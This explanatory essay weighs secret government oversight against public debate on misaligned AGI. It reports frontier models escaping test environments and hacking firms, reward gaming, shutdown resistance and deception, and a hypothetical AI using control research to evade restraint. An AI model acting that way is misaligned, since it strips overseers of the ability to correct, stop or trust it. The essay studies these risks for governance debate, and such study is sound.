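# Secret government committees or public debate: who should handle the danger of misaligned artificial general intelligence

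## What is proposed and what could be kept secret

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at least as good as skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build one. Some people who study AI, including some who build it, think such a system could pursue goals nobody intended and that people might then be unable to stop it. Others find this far-fetched. Governments have to decide who should handle this possible danger and how much to tell the public. One view is that closed national-security bodies should handle it, and that loud public warnings only distract from the harm AI already does through unfair automated decisions, surveillance, fraud and job loss. The other view is that secrecy makes mistakes more likely, concentrates power and takes away a decision that belongs to citizens.

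The question became practical in 2026, because officials now have real incidents to publish or keep secret. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) recounts how some frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) escaped their test environments and hacked real companies. An executive order that summer created a voluntary 30-day safety review for new models, which Sanger and Volz describe in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. House Democrats plan to investigate the AI companies, according to Johnson (2026) in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

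### Four terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, defines it as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. OpenAI's phrase, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) quote in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, is "generally smarter than humans". A law requiring a company to announce AGI would apply at quite different times under these two definitions, and the company would usually be the first to judge whether its system qualified.

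An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or breaks constraints, in ways its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two ways this can happen without malice. Developers may reward a model for something that only approximates what they want, and the model gets good at that instead. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. A model may also learn the wrong behavior even when its training is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

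A misplaced coin hurts nobody, but the worry is that a system with much wider abilities could have the same kind of fault, and might give false information or resist shutdown to keep pursuing the wrong goal. Developers cannot fully predict what a model will do after training, so evidence of such a fault comes largely from tests and incidents. Whoever holds the records of those tests and incidents therefore has most of the available information about the danger.

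Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The coin-seeking agent was misaligned, but its makers could switch it off, so they had not lost control of it. Official definitions differ on what counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A single model that engineers cannot reliably switch off would arguably meet the EU definition but fall well short of the report's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes passive loss of control, in which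 people hand over control themselves. Two officials could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same incident was a loss of control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions that must all hold for humans to lose control of an AI system: the system can undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and it is deployed where it has the opportunity. In February 2026 the report described early signs of the abilities, below the level that would enable loss of control. It also recorded wide disagreement among experts about the likelihood, with some calling the scenarios implausible and others regarding human extinction as a plausible outcome. By August the *Singapore Consensus* could cite newer research on systems undermining controls, but that evidence still concerned separate component abilities and did not show that current systems could cause a full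 loss of control.

A closed channel is a government body or procedure that keeps its members, evidence or decisions from the public. A channel can be closed even if none of its documents are classified. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an AP story based on unnamed sources, describes staff of a supposedly independent testing centre in the Commerce Department reporting informally to a White House office. AI companies are not closed channels by this definition, though they also keep a lot from the public. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them, for internal use only. A closed channel for AGI would therefore add government secrecy to company secrecy, and information could pass from the company to the government without the public seeing any of it.

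### Three claims in one proposal

The case for leaving AGI to closed bodies usually arrives as a single opinion. It contains three claims:

1. Closed channels should oversee the danger of misaligned AGI.
2. Public warnings about that danger displace everyday issues.
3. Public debate about it should therefore give way.

A person can hold any one of these and reject the other two.

Closed oversight makes sense only if there is something to oversee, and the people who propose versions of it do take the danger as real. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) considers AI that could automate military research and suggests considerable oversight by the national-security community, "if not outright nationalization". *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines whether the US government could classify AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act, which put knowledge of nuclear weapons under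 state secrecy. Publishing such research would then carry consequences like those for publishing any other classified material. A rule of that sort would restrict laboratory results but leave citizens free to discuss whether AGI is dangerous.

Closed oversight is also easy to confuse with a closed project to build AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. Its aim was to beat rivals to AGI, not to supervise a hazard. People who share the security outlook have objected. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless central project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports on a paper by former Google chief executive Eric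 Schmidt and two co-authors, who feared that the race could provoke a pre-emptive strike from China.

The complaint about distraction comes largely from sceptics. TVW summarises their view that doomsday talk takes attention from the more immediate effects of AI and could lead to rules that favour the technology giants over smaller competitors. Someone who thinks the danger imaginary has little reason to want a secret committee for it. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, and TVW quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". A closed state body with power over frontier models seems close to what he fears. People who believe in the danger can also accept that warning about it may reduce coverage of smaller problems, and the warning may still be worth giving.

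Others want the public alarm to stop for reasons unrelated to neglected everyday harms. David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's AI czar, dismissed a departing Anthropic engineer's warnings as "designed to scare the public" and, as Sanger and Volz report, as a way to bring on onerous regulation, which he opposed. Trump told a technology conference in September that AI safety was a hoax, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. If he is right, closed channels would have no danger to oversee.

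Even if closed oversight is wise and debate about AGI does displace other topics, it does not follow that the public should drop the subject. A committee can work while newspapers argue about the same danger, and an editor who finds that AGI has pushed job losses off the page can print more about job losses. The conclusion follows only if public debate also does too little to help handle the danger to be worth what it displaces. The word "therefore" implies that premise without any defense of it.

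The three claims are also in some tension. The likelier the danger, the stronger the case for assigning specialists to it, and the harder it is to call warnings about it a distraction. The claims fit together best if the danger is too remote to deserve wide public attention but too grave to ignore. That position is coherent, and governments do assign remote dangers to small groups of specialists, but it depends on how likely the danger is. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to go catastrophically wrong if people build it with present methods. He told TVW that the median AI researcher in a survey by AI Impacts saw something like a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone if development continues. Scher is a party to the dispute, and the survey only measures opinion. Still, anyone who accepts a figure even close to 10% will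 struggle to call the danger remote.

No prominent author appears to have defended all three claims together. The closest is an October 2026 column in Mint, *Anthropic isn’t the end of man*, which mocks fears of extinction and predicts that Washington will strictly control the public's access to powerful new models. But it predicts these controls rather than defending them, and the prediction is based more on cybersecurity than on misaligned AGI. The position is best understood as a combination of claims held by different people, several of whom would not want to be associated with one another, and refuting one claim does not refute the others.

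### Five things that can be secret

"Secrecy" covers at least five things here, and a government can hide any of them while publishing the rest.

1. *That the danger exists.* Before the first atomic test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life on Earth. They did calculations, argued for a while and concluded that it was safe. As Kokotajlo points out, the project worked hard to stay hidden even from Congress, so hardly anyone outside could have known that there was such a question to ask.

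2. *What systems can do and what has gone wrong.* After the public learned in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI and other firms disclosed further breakouts. They often did so weeks or months after the event, and sometimes only once independent researchers had found them, according to IBTimes UK.

3. *Technical details and model weights.* Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's permission. Methods of attack belong here as well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that four widely used chatbots had each supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack. It published that finding and withheld the prompts and methods its investigators had used to get past the safeguards, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped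 Plan Attacks During Testing* reports.

4. *The deliberations.* In November 2026 Trump's AI task force met to talk about how the government might persuade critical industries, banks and power companies among them, to report cyberattacks that involve AI. The account in IBTimes UK goes back to an administration spokesperson, who gave the topics. It contains nothing about who disagreed with whom, or why.

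5. *The rules and decisions.* Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has obeyed a rule they have never seen, or whether the rule was any good.

Much of the dispute over closed channels comes from treating these five items as one. Defenders of secrecy are often thinking of terrorists getting hold of model weights, while critics are often thinking of a few officials secretly making an enormous decision. Both can be right because they are talking about different items.

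Kokotajlo used to think openness in AGI development was bad because it would set off a race that someone would win by cutting corners on safety. He now believes that much of that race is happening anyway, and favours a compromise. The public would know what the latest systems can do and could watch and criticise the people making the hard decisions. Scientists could study the newest models and look for flaws in the safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Terrorists would not get the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, which is open to considering nationalization, also suggests that the government might forbid the open release of weights for systems that pose a credible national-security risk, or demand a safety case first. There is little disagreement about weights, and the dispute is mainly over the other four items.

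It also matters who information is kept secret from. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies share their internal systems' abilities, test results and safety measures with a selected group that includes relevant government agencies and company staff with security clearance. This would make the companies much more transparent to the officials who receive the information, but citizens would know as little as before.

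The five cannot be fully separated. The GAO's audit shows that hiding technical details also keeps the public from knowing some of what the systems can do. Its investigators built their attack plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked which details had come from which source, and the GAO pointed to further information in its methodology. Anthropic objected that the tests covered a single moment and involved too few trials for statistical significance, and the GAO agreed. There are good reasons to withhold a recipe for getting past safeguards, but without it outsiders cannot repeat the tests, so readers have to rely on someone else's account of how much the chatbots contributed.

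Companies that don't disclose what their models can do may also leave the public unaware of the danger. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises the possibility that companies could become able to make their leading models substantially more intelligent without anyone outside knowing. It would then be hard to tell whether emergency measures were needed. Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a new frontier ability three to nine months after it first appears. If he is roughly right, the public can be unaware of a new ability for months without any official deciding to conceal it, because the company has not yet announced the model.

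## The case for closed national-security channels

When a company keeps quiet about a new model for months, it alone decides what everyone else learns. Supporters of closed channels want the government to share in that decision because they class AGI with nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. It calls superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, "inescapably a matter of national security".

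"Superintelligence Strategy" describes three threats. Rival states may race for dominance, terrorists may use AI to make bioweapons or attack power grids, and an AI system may escape human control. The paper argues that loss of control is a matter for security agencies because a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state as well. Its remedies come from nuclear strategy. States would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for total dominance. They would also track advanced AI chips, much as they track uranium, and guard model weights against theft.

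None of this justifies secrecy. Deterrence requires rivals to have some idea of what the other side is building, so Hendrycks and colleagues ask for transparency into data centres and clearly communicated steps of escalation. A government that hid everything about its largest AI project would leave nervous rivals guessing whether to attack it. The claim that the public should know less because the issue concerns national security needs further arguments, which vary a good deal in quality.

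### Details that help attackers

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His simplest case is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea can be hazardous even without such data, because a capable team that learns a fission bomb is possible can work out the details. The subtlest hazard is drawing attention to information that is already available. An attacker has to search for a good option among countless ways to do harm, so experts who publicly discuss a country's worst vulnerability shorten the search, even if every fact they mention was already in a library.

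The argument for secrecy holds only if attackers lack the information, publishing it would give it to them, and the resulting harm would outweigh the benefit to defenders. These conditions are plausibly met for model weights and for tested methods of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. The GAO evidently thought so when it published its finding about the four chatbots but withheld its prompts.

The argument for secrecy is much less plausible for evidence of misalignment. Knowing that a model sometimes resists shutdown is of little use to a terrorist, but very useful to researchers who might fix the fault and to customers who were about to put the model in charge of something. Some cases fall in between. A full account of how a model broke out of its test environment might reveal a hole in software that many other firms also run, and attackers could exploit it before those firms repaired it.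 That is a reason to delay publication until the hole is repaired.

Bostrom's catalogue lists the ways in which true information can do harm, but he did not offer it as a case for secrecy. He left open how common those harms are and how they compare with the benefits. He thought the best response to a hazard was often to do nothing, because ignorance is also dangerous. He also warned that clumsy suppression backfires. When Margaret Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, it became a bestseller. An adversary who notices that a government is hiding an idea may also conclude that the idea is valuable.

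Bostrom also quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's short essay on secrecy and national security, "The Weapon of Openness". Kantrowitz observed that many insiders owe their power chiefly to their access to classified information, so it is unsurprising that they see publication as a danger to the nation. He also claimed that unilateral openness in peacetime would make a country militarily stronger, a bold claim that Bostrom reports without testing. The point about motives is also fairly weak, since an official can enjoy having a secret and still be right to keep it. But it is a good reason to ask officials which attacker they have in mind and what that attacker would do with the information.

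### News that spurs rivals

Information can also lead people who mean no harm to cause it. Suppose a company announces that its system can now do the work of its own researchers. Competitors learn that this is possible and that they are behind, so they may drop some safety testing to catch up.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom explains how openness could shrink the leading developer's lead. If every developer has the same algorithms and source code, only chips and data separate them. He then supposes that a control measure takes six months of extra work after the rest of the AI is finished. A team that is two years ahead could do that work and stay in front, but a team that is two weeks ahead would lose its lead to somebody who might be less careful. The same problem applies to safety measures that make a system perform worse, such as Bostrom's example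 of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a comfortable lead could use without being overtaken.

A larger field also makes it more likely that somebody will go ahead without safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that each team near the front has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others. With ten teams, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

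This reasoning mostly concerns sharing code and scientific results. Bostrom was less sure about sharing news of what systems can do. He thought such news might worsen the race in some models, but would also help society oversee AI and prepare for it. He also thought timing mattered. Results that a lab publishes long before AI becomes dangerous will have spread anyway by the time it does, so early openness does little harm. His paper therefore gives more support to a late-stage ban on publishing source code than to a ban on announcing a breakthrough.

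Kokotajlo changed his mind about openness largely because he changed his mind about how announcements affect rivals. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* he explains that he once expected news of AGI milestones to make rivals speed up, but now thinks they will be racing about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects the Chinese Communist Party to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public does not.

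Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Its leaders kept it secret from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, yet he says Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. He concludes that if a company published its safety case and a list of what its internal systems can do, the information would mostly be things Beijing already knew from spying or that would not help it go faster. He expects company leaders and the White House to exaggerate how much publication would help Beijing.

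The reversal depends on two guesses about rivals, that they are already near full speed and that their spies are good. If a foreign government were holding back money or chips because it doubted that AGI was close, a public demonstration could still change its mind. Partial secrecy can also help, since a rival who steals some of the documents may still be slower than one who can read all of them in a journal. One wartime project cannot show how often secrecy fails against foreign spies, and Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his view. Still, the Manhattan Project is a counterexample to the assumption that an official secret stays hidden from the people it is aimed at, since a determined foreign intelligence service learned the secret while most of Congress did not.

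The racing argument also depends on the leader using a secret lead for safety. Six spare months don't help if the team uses them to build something more powerful, and Kokotajlo expects a secret project to do this by having its AI automate the project's own research. Outsiders would have no way to tell how the project was using its lead. Bostrom's earlier paper warns of a related problem with weapons. A country may be able to keep secret only about one generation of technology beyond what its enemy has. If so, inventing faster does not lengthen the lead, and both countries reach more destructive weapons sooner.

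Secrecy helps a leader in AGI development who intends to slow down alone, but it hinders rivals who might agree to slow down together, because each would want to know roughly what the other had. Kokotajlo thinks a serious slowdown would have to come through international agreement.

### Expertise and speed

Governments know things about foreign AI projects that companies do not, and they have experience handling emergencies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would happen if the US government took over AGI development and ran it as a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it should, but several of her points support the view that at least some of the work has to happen in secret.

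One argument for closed channels concerns theft. A RAND report she cites found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a hostile state or another well-resourced thief from stealing model weights. Another argument concerns foreign intelligence. She wants a special body to follow adversaries' progress and prepare for situations such as stolen weights or a threat of military action. This body would presumably rely on sources it could not name in public.

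Another argument for closed channels is speed. A dangerous ability could appear during training, well before the model's planned release, and the engineers would know first. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency line modelled on CRITIC, which the United States set up in 1959 to carry urgent warnings from its agencies to top officials, including the President. According to a declassified CIA report, in its first year CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. As of 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it, which it did to all recipients at once and ahead of less urgent traffic. There is little public information about how CRITIC works now.

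It is a good precedent for moving a warning quickly, but somebody first has to recognise the danger, and with AI that is the harder part. Hastings-Woodhouse looked for existing rules that specify which abilities developers must report and which tests would reveal them, and found none that were adequate. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to share their test results with the government but did not specify which tests to run, and his successor's administration revoked it in January 2025. The companies' own safety frameworks often leave their danger thresholds vague. Hastings-Woodhouse calls for a large research effort to fix this, and much of the relevant talent works in companies and universities.

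Secrecy makes it harder to consult outside experts, because each one who joins a classified discussion might leak it. Kokotajlo expects the White House to bring in very few of them for that reason. The agencies would then have expertise about adversaries and emergencies, but might have too few people who understand why a trained model has picked up the wrong goal.

A fast private line to the President does not require the public to stay ignorant. An agency can have secret sources and emergency cables, and the government can still tell people the next week what happened.

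### Candour

People say different things when they expect to be quoted. An adviser who thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's best model is deceiving its makers may not want that figure published under her name. A colleague who thinks the fear is overblown may be just as reluctant to say so while the public is alarmed. If both keep quiet, the committee decides with less information than its members have.

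Central banking offers some evidence that officials debate more openly in private. Bostrom cites a 2008 study by Meade and Stasavage of the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve body that sets American interest rates. After the committee decided to publish detailed transcripts of its meetings, members appeared to voice less dissent, and the quality of debate seemed to fall. The comparison with AGI is fair, despite the great difference in subject, because in both cases a small group of specialists must make a judgement under uncertainty, knowing that its words can move markets.

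The central bankers, however, were inhibited specifically by the publication of who had said what. The Federal Reserve announces and explains its interest-rate decisions, and outside economists can check its reasons against public data. A closed AI channel organised the same way would be considerably more open than the word "closed" suggests, because it would publish its decisions and the evidence for them while keeping its members' remarks private.

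Privacy also shields people only from the public, not from their colleagues and their boss. Bostrom suspects that groupthink harms safety work more than work on performance. A team soon finds out if its system performs badly, but it can fool itself about safety for a long time because it gets less feedback from real results. He thinks outsiders might help correct this bias. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical staff to be able to dissent anonymously even inside a secret government project, which would hardly be necessary if secrecy were enough to make people frank.

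### Panic and politics

Another worry is that informing the public could frighten voters into pushing politicians toward gestures that do nothing about the actual danger. It could also make AI safety a partisan issue, so that people's views on it follow from how they vote. This has already begun, with a president calling AI safety a hoax.

How someone describes a danger can matter as well as the facts, because, as Bostrom points out, a vivid account of an event can set off psychological reactions that a dry account would not. His paper on openness describes two views of wide public involvement in advanced AI without choosing between them. Technocrats fear it would produce "more heat than light". They might cite the European debate over genetically modified crops, where it can look as if a beneficial technology would have met fewer obstacles had scientists and political elites dominated the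 conversation. Supporters of direct democracy think the matter is too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders, who may have narrow interests.

Genetically modified crops are an odd precedent for anyone who takes misaligned AGI seriously. The complaint is that the public slowed down a safe and useful technology, but if AGI might escape human control, slowing it down is not obviously a loss. Someone who believes in the danger would have to argue instead that the public slows down the wrong things, for example by getting chatbots out of schools while ignoring the training of the next frontier model. This could happen, but it is a guess about public opinion, and the history of the crops does little to support it.

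People who run a project can also easily mistake opposition for panic. Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of a secret AGI project will fear public backlash, general chaos, and being shut down. The leaders of the Manhattan Project had a similar fear about Congress. But a legislature that learns what a project is doing and stops paying for it is making a decision it has every right to make, rather than panicking. Secrecy may also only postpone the uproar, since people who first hear of a danger through a leak will be angry about the concealment as well.

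### Keeping secrets from the AI

The arguments so far could also apply, with small changes, to a laboratory that works on viruses. AI adds another reason for secrecy, because an advanced system might read the minutes of meetings about how to handle it.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, propose that a committee in charge of a powerful AI system should be able to discuss it where the system cannot observe them. They compare this to a performance review, which goes better if the reviewers can talk without the employee in the room. They imagine a committee member who suspects that the system is misaligned and should be shut down. If she proposes this, her colleagues may vote her down, and the system may hear of the proposal and act to make a later shutdown harder. She might therefore say nothing, and the committee would lose a warning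 it badly needed.

The reasoning depends on a system that can learn or infer what the committee said and would act to avoid shutdown. If both conditions hold, the case for privacy seems strong. It is also narrow, since Critch and Krueger want to hide the conversation from the system and do not say it must be hidden from citizens.

It is hard for a committee to publish its discussions for people without also exposing them to AI, because developers train models on large amounts of public text and many models can search the web. Even if a meeting is classified and closed to journalists, someone can still reveal its contents to an AI system by pasting in the notes to get a summary.

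Critch and Krueger acknowledge two difficulties. People who trust in their privacy may not notice when it has broken down. A system that serves a committee may also need to understand how the committee reaches its decisions, which conflicts with keeping its deliberations private. They present the idea as a subject for research and do not predict that the imagined scene will happen.

Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, takes this idea much further in *Counter-productivity and suspicion* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025). He examines a simple policy for people who worry about how to control a superintelligent AI whose goals may conflict with human interests, which is not to talk about the problem. He gives two arguments for it.

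The argument from counter-productivity is that if people don't keep their work and discussions about the control problem secret, a misaligned AGI could use them to avoid restraint.

Hiding the literature from an AGI matters most if the AGI could exploit what it reads but couldn't work out the same things for itself. If it is far more capable than its makers, hiding the literature gains them little. Secrecy also matters less if the protections still work when the AGI knows about them. Cryptographers generally aim for this by assuming that an attacker knows how a cipher works and keeping only the key secret. Whether protections against an AGI could be that robust is an open question.

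Stenseke's argument conflicts with Bostrom's 2017 paper, which found openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least where it did not reveal too much else. Bostrom was weighing what competing developers and outside researchers would do with the information, whereas Stenseke is worried about what the AI would do with it. A laboratory still has to choose between publishing its work, so that outside researchers may find mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, and hiding it to keep whatever advantage comes from surprise. Nobody knows how large either effect would be, though today's researchers can already find mistakes, while the AGI that might benefit from reading the work does not yet exist.

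The argument from suspicion holds that if people openly discuss how to control an AGI, they may look threatening to it, which raises the risk that it will treat humanity as a threat. This assumes that the AGI would read human writing as evidence of human intentions, and that it would think better of us if the writing stopped. The second assumption is doubtful. Scholars have discussed the control problem for decades, and films about hostile machines are older still. An AGI that knew this history and noticed researchers suddenly go silent might find that more alarming than open discussion.

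Stenseke considers objections to both arguments for the policy of silence and finds them unsuccessful. After considering objections to the policy itself, he finds it inconclusive whether anyone should adopt it. These verdicts are compatible because he claims only "pro tanto" support for the policy, meaning that the arguments count in its favour but other considerations may outweigh them. He thinks the arguments probably also apply, though less directly, to research on alignment, which tries to give AI systems the right goals in the first place. He also recommends topics that people can safely discuss whether or not they adopt the policy.

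These arguments seem to face an especially serious objection when used to support a secret committee. The committee would need money, staff and a legal basis, and it is hard to see how it could get them if nobody may say what it is for. Nearly everyone would also have to stay silent. If only American researchers stopped publishing, the AGI could still read plenty of work published elsewhere.

### Officials who want the power

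All the arguments for closed state channels assume that officials who learn of the danger will try to guard against it. They might instead see an opportunity, which is the fear behind the forum post *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*. Its title refers to information that leads to bad outcomes if a large part of society knows it.

The post describes it as a bad outcome if the upper levels of any government or military come to understand the danger accurately. The argument is that if researchers find a reliable way to give an AGI whatever goals they choose, they could have it promote the flourishing of all sentient life, but somebody could also use the same method to give it any other goal. An official who understands this will eventually ask whose goals the AGI should have, and may realize they could be his own or his country's.

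Some evidence supports this fear. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress took AGI seriously and urged the United States to race for it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could give one state a monopoly on power and lead rivals to consider sabotage, and in the same paper they advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons. Bostrom had foreseen a milder outcome, in which openness about what AI systems can do would help governments know more precisely when and where to intervene, making nationalization more likely. He thought whether this was bad depended on who would otherwise control advanced AI.

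The post is equally opposed to the general public understanding the problem accurately, because it holds that most people's values are not safe to impose on the future either. It would allow vague warnings that more capable AI will end badly, since these might be enough to bring in regulation. A small group of philosophically educated altruists, probably from the author's own community, would make the final choice of goals. The author admits to disliking how this looks. The group would be the most closed channel of all, with no election or court to hold it accountable. The case for trusting its members is that the struggle to win and keep power corrupts people, but holding power does not. Even if that is true, it supports trusting them only if nobody would struggle over control of the future.

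The case for closed channels is stronger on the problem than on the solution. An agency whose job is to stay ahead of China will read a report of a dangerous new AI ability both as a warning and as a description of something it wants. The fewer people who see the report, the fewer can object if the agency decides to pursue that ability. Kokotajlo, too, fears that a closed project would give a few people unprecedented power.

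### What each argument would keep secret

A government might hide five things: that the danger exists, what systems can do and what has gone wrong, technical details and model weights, the deliberations, and the rules and decisions. The arguments for closed channels apply to quite different parts of this list.

| Argument | What it supports keeping secret |
|---|---|
| Details help attackers | Technical details and weights; reports of incidents until firms have repaired the flaw |
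| News spurs rivals | Code and algorithms; new abilities, if rivals would not find out anyway |
| Expertise and speed | Intelligence about foreign projects; an emergency while it lasts |
| Candour | The deliberations, and chiefly who said what |
| Panic and politics | What has gone wrong; in the extreme version, that the danger exists |
| Private talk about an AI system | The deliberations, from the system concerned |
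| Counter-productivity | Technical work on control; decisions about how to use it |
| Suspicion | Any open discussion of the control problem, and so that the danger exists |

Only the arguments from panic and from suspicion support hiding that the danger exists, and they are among the weakest. It is also too late to hide the danger, since newspapers already write about it.

The case for secrecy is almost as weak for the rules and decisions. There is some reason to hide the parts that describe how people would restrain an uncontrolled system, because disclosure could make those measures less effective. An agency might also reasonably withhold its plans for a live emergency. Neither reason applies to rules about which tests companies must run before releasing a model, or which official may stop a release.

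The committee's deliberations have a better claim to secrecy, provided that it publishes its decisions and the reasons for them. The case for keeping model weights and attack methods secret is strong, and few people dispute it. It is harder to decide whether to keep secret what systems can do and what has gone wrong. There can be good reasons to withhold such information for a time, because attackers could exploit an unrepaired flaw and rivals might react to news of a breakthrough. Those reasons lapse once firms have fixed the flaw or rivals have learned of the breakthrough on their own.

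## The claim that public warnings distract from everyday harms

People who call public warnings a distraction object to the room AGI takes up in newspapers, legislatures and research budgets. Most of them have no secret to protect and want more public discussion of wrongful arrests, surveillance and lost jobs, which they think talk of extinction gets in the way of. The arguments for closed channels, by contrast, mostly concern the damage that information could do if it got out.

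The complaint that public warnings distract from everyday harms spread in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It returned in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for treating people inside the industry as the experts in the debate that followed and ignoring most of the industry's critics.

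### Finite attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, explain how one worry could crowd out another. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics have limited time, and grant money spent on one problem can't go to another. People also learn from each other what to worry about, so public discussion tends to settle on a few subjects. The four AI researchers think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely, partly because an AI would need people until mining, chip-making and power generation were fully automated. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which could also end the species but receives little funding because other problems are more pressing.

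They also argue that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that work on known harms does not impair work on existential risk. For example, limiting the open release of models makes sense as a way to stop an AI from spreading beyond human control, but it could make models harder to inspect and help a few companies keep a monopoly. Training people to resist manipulation by chatbots is useful today and would still be useful if a superintelligence tried to manipulate them.

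The trade-off between work on everyday harms and work on existential risk can run in both directions, though not for every measure. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing bias and toxic language from training data, which some accounts of existential risk imply would be ineffective against that risk. A regulator who spends a year on this has a year less to find out whether models resist shutdown.

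Other writers put more emphasis on the harms that they think get too little attention. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that managers use to cheat workers of wages. They want policymakers to rely on research into these harms instead of what they call junk science from corporate laboratories. The law professor Ryan Calo writes in Undark that society could in theory deal with both kinds of danger, but that in practice "money and attention are finite".

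Some people who take the extinction risk seriously share part of the complaint. In *AI’s future worries us. So does AI’s present* (The Boston Globe, 2023), research fellows at the Center for AI Safety criticise a remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. An interviewer had asked him why he did not speak up when Google fired Timnit Gebru, who had raised concerns about AI's present harms. Hinton clearly used the larger danger to play down the smaller one, replying that her concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. The fellows agreed with him that the future danger was real, but thought this was the wrong way to talk about AI.

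Someone who calls public warnings about AGI a distraction is making two claims. The first is that attention to AGI reduces attention to everyday harms, which evidence could confirm or refute. The second is that AGI deserves the attention less, which depends on how likely and how bad the danger is. Richards and colleagues accept that some research on existential risk is worthwhile and deny only that it belongs among the world's top priorities. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could accept everything they say about finite attention and still conclude that AGI deserves more of it than everyday harms do.

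### Who gains from talk of doom

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) adds a motive for such warnings. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making in Europe, he recounts that American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed to ask for more research whenever evidence showed that smoking was harmful. He argues that AI executives have found a new method, which is to talk about enormous future dangers so that present ones look small and only the makers of the technology seem able to handle it.

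Kayser-Bril's evidence is largely about timing. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the language of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

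Calo suggests two ways the companies could profit. Reducing bias or compensating displaced workers is expensive, whereas a response to extinction risk might consist of white papers and a few workshops. Warning that a product could end civilization is also good marketing, because it makes the product seem powerful and worth buying. The Boston Globe essay adds that companies that say they favour regulation have resisted proposals that would interfere with their business, such as limits on the data they collect for training.

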